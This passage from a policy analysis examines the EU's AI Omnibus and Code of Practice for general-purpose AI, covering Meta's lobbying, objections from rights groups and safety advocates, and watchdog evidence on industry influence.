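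Industry thought the result fell short. Meta dismissed the proposal in December as "limited adjustments", and in March it warned that "incremental adjustments will lead to failure". Both comments came before the final text, which was less favourable to Meta on marking and sensitive data than the proposal had been. Meta's disappointment is understandable, because the rules it most wanted to remove all remain. Companies that make high-risk systems have less reason to complain, since they got at least half of the two-year delay that the European executives had requested.

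### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The first investigations, over the hacking incidents, concern OpenAI and Anthropic rather than Meta. Because Meta did not sign the Code, the AI Office has to examine whatever other evidence of compliance the company offers.

The first fine is probably some time away. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt detailed procedural rules for these cases, and a draft appeared only in October 2026. The Commission must also send its preliminary findings to the provider and give it a chance to respond before imposing a fine.

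The AI Office's capacity may matter as much as its powers. The Omnibus gives it many more AI systems to supervise and requires that it receive "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

### The data omnibus

The companion proposal on data, which Parliament and the national governments are still negotiating, may turn out to be more valuable to Meta than the AI Omnibus. Its Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on "legitimate interest" to develop and run AI with personal data. Under this ground in EU data protection law, a company does not need people's consent if its reasons for using their data outweigh their interests and rights. Meta already relies on it to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and says that disputes with regulators and activists delayed those plans by a year. In its December paper, Meta called Article 88c "pivotal" and asked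 legislators to keep it in a simpler form. But Meta wants them to delete Article 88b, which would require websites to respect automatic signals about whether a user consents to tracking.

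## How did critics respond, and did Meta's lobbying shape the result?

Two groups opposed a delay, mostly to defend different parts of the Act. Digital rights and consumer organisations wanted the high-risk rules to start on time, because those rules protect people when an AI system helps decide whether they get a job or a loan. AI safety advocates cared most about the GPAI rules, which Meta wanted to remove. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but not the GPAI rules. Two lobbying watchdogs blamed the Omnibus on Meta and other large technology companies, but there is little evidence that Meta itself changed the outcome.

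### The rights groups

On 9 July 2025, six days after the European executives asked for a two-year pause, a coalition of critics wrote to the Commission to oppose it. They included European Digital Rights (EDRi), the consumer organisation BEUC and CDT Europe, which works on technology and civil liberties. Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) counts more than 50 organisations, experts and academics as signatories, while Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* counts 43 associations. The critics objected to delaying the Act and to reopening it, since any amendment could weaken protections that had taken years to negotiate.

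The Commission reopened the Act anyway. As Parliament and the governments prepared to negotiate in 2026, forty organisations asked them to reject the AI Omnibus outright. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, the organisations argued that the Omnibus left people without timely protection from high-risk systems such as biometric identification and AI in schools. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amnesty also criticised the exemption for systems already on sale for rewarding companies that launch products before the duties begin.

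The rights groups were especially angry that the Commission proposed to delete a public registration duty. Under the Act, a company whose system falls in a sensitive area can decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. Article 49(2) requires the company to register that decision in an EU database, so that outsiders can at least see who has claimed the exemption. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the result of deleting this duty "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". The watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote him in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026).

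Parliament and the governments both restored registration in their negotiating positions but dropped some of the details that companies would have to enter, including the reason for the exemption. A journalist could therefore find out that a company had exempted its exam-grading software, but not why. The forty organisations also complained that all three institutions wanted to limit the power of equality and human rights bodies to demand documents directly from companies and public authorities.

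The rights groups pointed out that the Commission had produced no impact assessment for the Omnibus, just as Meta had complained that legislators added the GPAI rules without one. Each side raised the objection against measures it disliked. But the rights groups also pointed out that the high-risk duties had not started, so nobody had seen how they worked in practice.

### Could the high-risk rules have started on time?

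The best reply to the rights groups is that companies cannot reasonably be expected to meet duties before the standards for meeting them are finished. If legislators had rejected the Omnibus, as the forty organisations asked, a company selling hiring software would have had to decide for itself from August 2026 what counted as adequate accuracy or risk management, without knowing whether the authorities would agree.

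This is a good argument for a delay, although standards are optional and a well-resourced company could have complied without them. It does not justify the rest of the proposal, because a company can fill in a database entry without a technical standard, and late standards are no reason to restrict what a human rights body can ask for. In a report summarised by the Future of Life Institute, Marcel Mir Teijeiro and Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab suggested fixes to the Omnibus. They welcomed the return of registration, supported a legal guarantee of resources for the AI Office and preferred the governments' more cautious treatment of regulated products.

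Other critics thought a delay would leave the Act's real faults in place. *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), published in The Regulatory Review shortly before the Commission's proposal, argues that "pauses do not solve design flaws, they expose them". It says the Act is too rigid for a technology that develops unpredictably, and that even the Act's broad definition of AI could be out of date by 2027. It therefore recommends that the EU build in ways to track the law's effects and change course. After the Omnibus became law, Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only gained time.

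That is roughly right for the hiring-software company, which will face much the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. It is less accurate for machinery makers, who got a different legal regime. The delay also leaves unresolved a disagreement between Raposo and the rights groups about what needs fixing. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while the rights groups think it already lets too many companies exempt themselves.

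### The safety advocates

In mid-2025 many safety advocates worried that companies would water down the Code of Practice. On 25 June more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to von der Leyen to defend it. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They warned that the main GPAI providers "have drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* adds that the signatories objected to the March draft because it made it optional to assess effects on fundamental rights.

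Rights groups had raised the same problem in March in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They protested that the draft had moved risks to fundamental rights, and the risk of models producing child sexual abuse material, into a voluntary appendix. The two camps therefore shared a concern about the Code, though they later concentrated on different rules.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the voluntary Code's success by how many large American companies signed it. Any of those companies could then demand a weaker text by threatening not to sign. Paul Nemitz is a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They gave Meta as an example because it had announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that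 it would not sign. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, however, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would refuse unless the Code changed significantly.

Nemitz and Oueslati recommended that the Commission give the Code general validity, which would have made it the official yardstick for every provider, including those that hadn't signed. The Commission never did so, and the Omnibus has since removed the option. If Nemitz and Oueslati were right that general validity would have put pressure on companies outside the Code, its removal helps Meta a little.

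*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025), published a few hours before the final Code, made the most direct case against pausing the GPAI rules. Laura Caroli had worked on the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which took part in drafting the Code. They noted that the duties were in the Act itself, whose text and dates companies had known since mid-2024. Many of the companies facing the strictest duties had already published safety frameworks under voluntary commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry practice. A delay would therefore have penalised the companies that had prepared on time.

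Caroli and Uuk made the duties sound clearer than they were, since even supporters of the GPAI rules thought the Act needed the Code to explain them. But Caroli and Uuk's point about existing practice is hard for Meta to answer. If its closest competitors could accept the Code, Meta needed to show why compliance was impractical for it in particular, which it doesn't do in its papers. The Center for AI Safety had predicted that providers would probably comply with the Code because it would reduce their legal uncertainty. The prediction was correct for most large developers, and Meta was the conspicuous exception.

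By 2026, the safety advocates had shifted from defending the rules to demanding that the Commission use them. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, reports that Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, joined several members of Parliament in asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a longer list of requests that The Future Society and two other non-profits, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent to EU leaders in November. The non-profits wanted the Commission to follow up its questions to companies with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

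They also wanted the EU to check the computing power and test results that providers report, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations. This matters for Meta, which has not signed the Code, because an AI Office that cannot verify such claims would have to take much of what Meta reports on trust.

### What the lobbying watchdogs found

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, published their study in January 2026 to persuade legislators to reject the Omnibus. They compared the Commission's proposed articles on data protection and AI with the lobbying papers of technology companies and trade associations, and found three matches in the proposed changes to the AI Act.

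| Proposed change | Lobbyists whose papers match it | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| No registration for companies that exempt themselves | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Put registration back in their negotiating positions, with fewer details |
| Later start for the high-risk duties | CCIA, DigitalEurope, Meta | Accepted the delay, with fixed dates |
| Wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | Google, Information Technology Industry Council | Accepted it, with a stricter test |

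Meta's own papers appear only once, and they match the Commission's proposal only loosely. Meta had asked for an open-ended pause of the whole Act. The request from DigitalEurope, a trade association, was much closer to the moving date that the Commission proposed. It wanted the high-risk duties to wait until at least 12 months after the relevant standards were published, a design Meta disliked.

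Meta may still have contributed to the closer matches, because it belongs to some of the associations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say that all the Big Tech companies are members of DigitalEurope. But an association's paper combines requests from many companies, so it is not clear from the wording which member asked for what.

Some of the Commission's data protection proposals also go in the direction companies lobbied for without matching their wording. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed to let companies refuse if someone "abuses" the right. Both changes would help Google, but they set different tests. The watchdogs conclude that insurers, rather than Big Tech, were mainly responsible for the proposal to loosen the rules on automated decisions.

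The study also reports that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Meta accounts for only part of this. *Innovation or irrelevance*, a critical account by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, says that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025. In the first half of that year, large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, most often about AI. This access makes influence more plausible, but the figures don't show what the companies gained from it.

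Meta had met 38 times with far-right members of the current Parliament, compared with once in the previous term. In one week in December 2025 it met four of them, and most of those meetings covered the digital omnibus. The comparison between terms is imperfect because the far right gained seats in 2024 and, until late 2023, only some members had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The December meetings came too late to affect the Commission's proposal. They could have affected Parliament's position, but many members outside the far right also voted for it.

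The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that collects companies' replies to allegations against them, invited Meta to respond to the study. Its page on the dispute, *EU*, lists no response from Meta. Google and Microsoft did not respond either. Companies often ignore criticism of this kind, so the lack of a reply does not mean Meta accepts the allegations.

### Better evidence from the Code of Practice

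The same two watchdogs had a stronger case in 2025, when they investigated the drafting of the Code. They interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers, including one in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes how the organisers invited Meta and other model providers to separate workshops with the people leading the drafting. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to insiders, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when little was left to change.

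One reason to consult the providers separately was that they would have to carry out the measures. Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. Caroli and Uuk called the separate consultation understandable but objected that civil society did not get the same treatment.

The watchdogs could also compare successive drafts. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of mandatory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft moved it. That draft also softened several copyright duties that the two companies had opposed. For example, it replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. A specific request followed by a matching change is much better evidence of influence than a general resemblance, though the drafters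 could still have had their own reasons.

But the closest match between what companies asked for and the final code involves Google and Microsoft. Meta attacked the draft in more general terms in its paper, and rejected even the final version. Meta may have helped to weaken a code that it then declined to sign, which would support Nemitz and Oueslati's warning about threats to stay out of the code. Its competitors, which signed, probably gained more from the softer text.

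### How much was Meta's doing?

The most likely explanation for the Omnibus is that Meta added some weight to a campaign that would have won a delay for high-risk systems anyway. Several governments and many European companies wanted that delay, and the standards were late. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission's internal talks were already limited to high-risk systems in June 2025, four months before Meta asked for a pause of the whole Act.

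The watchdogs' method would tend to overstate any company's influence, because they started from changes the Commission had proposed and looked for lobbyists who wanted them. They did not count the requests the Commission refused, which in Meta's case include the largest ones. Meta's more distinctive requests would be a better test of its influence than the delay, which many others also wanted. For example, Meta asked for later GPAI fines and a duty on regulators to promote innovation, and the adopted law contains neither.

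Meta's competitors may have hurt its case by signing the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that Draghi, in the speech calling for a pause in the high-risk rules, said the codes signed by most major developers, together with the Commission's guidelines, had "clarified responsibilities" for the stage before those rules. Meta could not easily present the GPAI rules as unworkable when most of the companies subject to them had agreed to a way of complying.

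Meta could still have influenced the result, because lobbyists can shape a law long before they file a formal submission, or work through trade groups and governments. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that by late April 2025, the US mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter that criticised the Code and pushed for a pause of the Act. Whether Meta encouraged the letter is unknown.

Most of the documents that could settle whether Meta's lobbying shaped the Omnibus are in the Commission's files. Minutes of its meetings with Meta before 19 November 2025 would show what the company asked for in private and how officials replied. Earlier drafts of the Omnibus would show whether the length or scope of the delay changed after those meetings. Internal emails might reveal whether officials took an idea from Meta's papers or had already settled on it for other reasons. It would be just as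 useful to learn whether the Commission ever seriously considered delaying the GPAI rules and, if so, who persuaded it not to.
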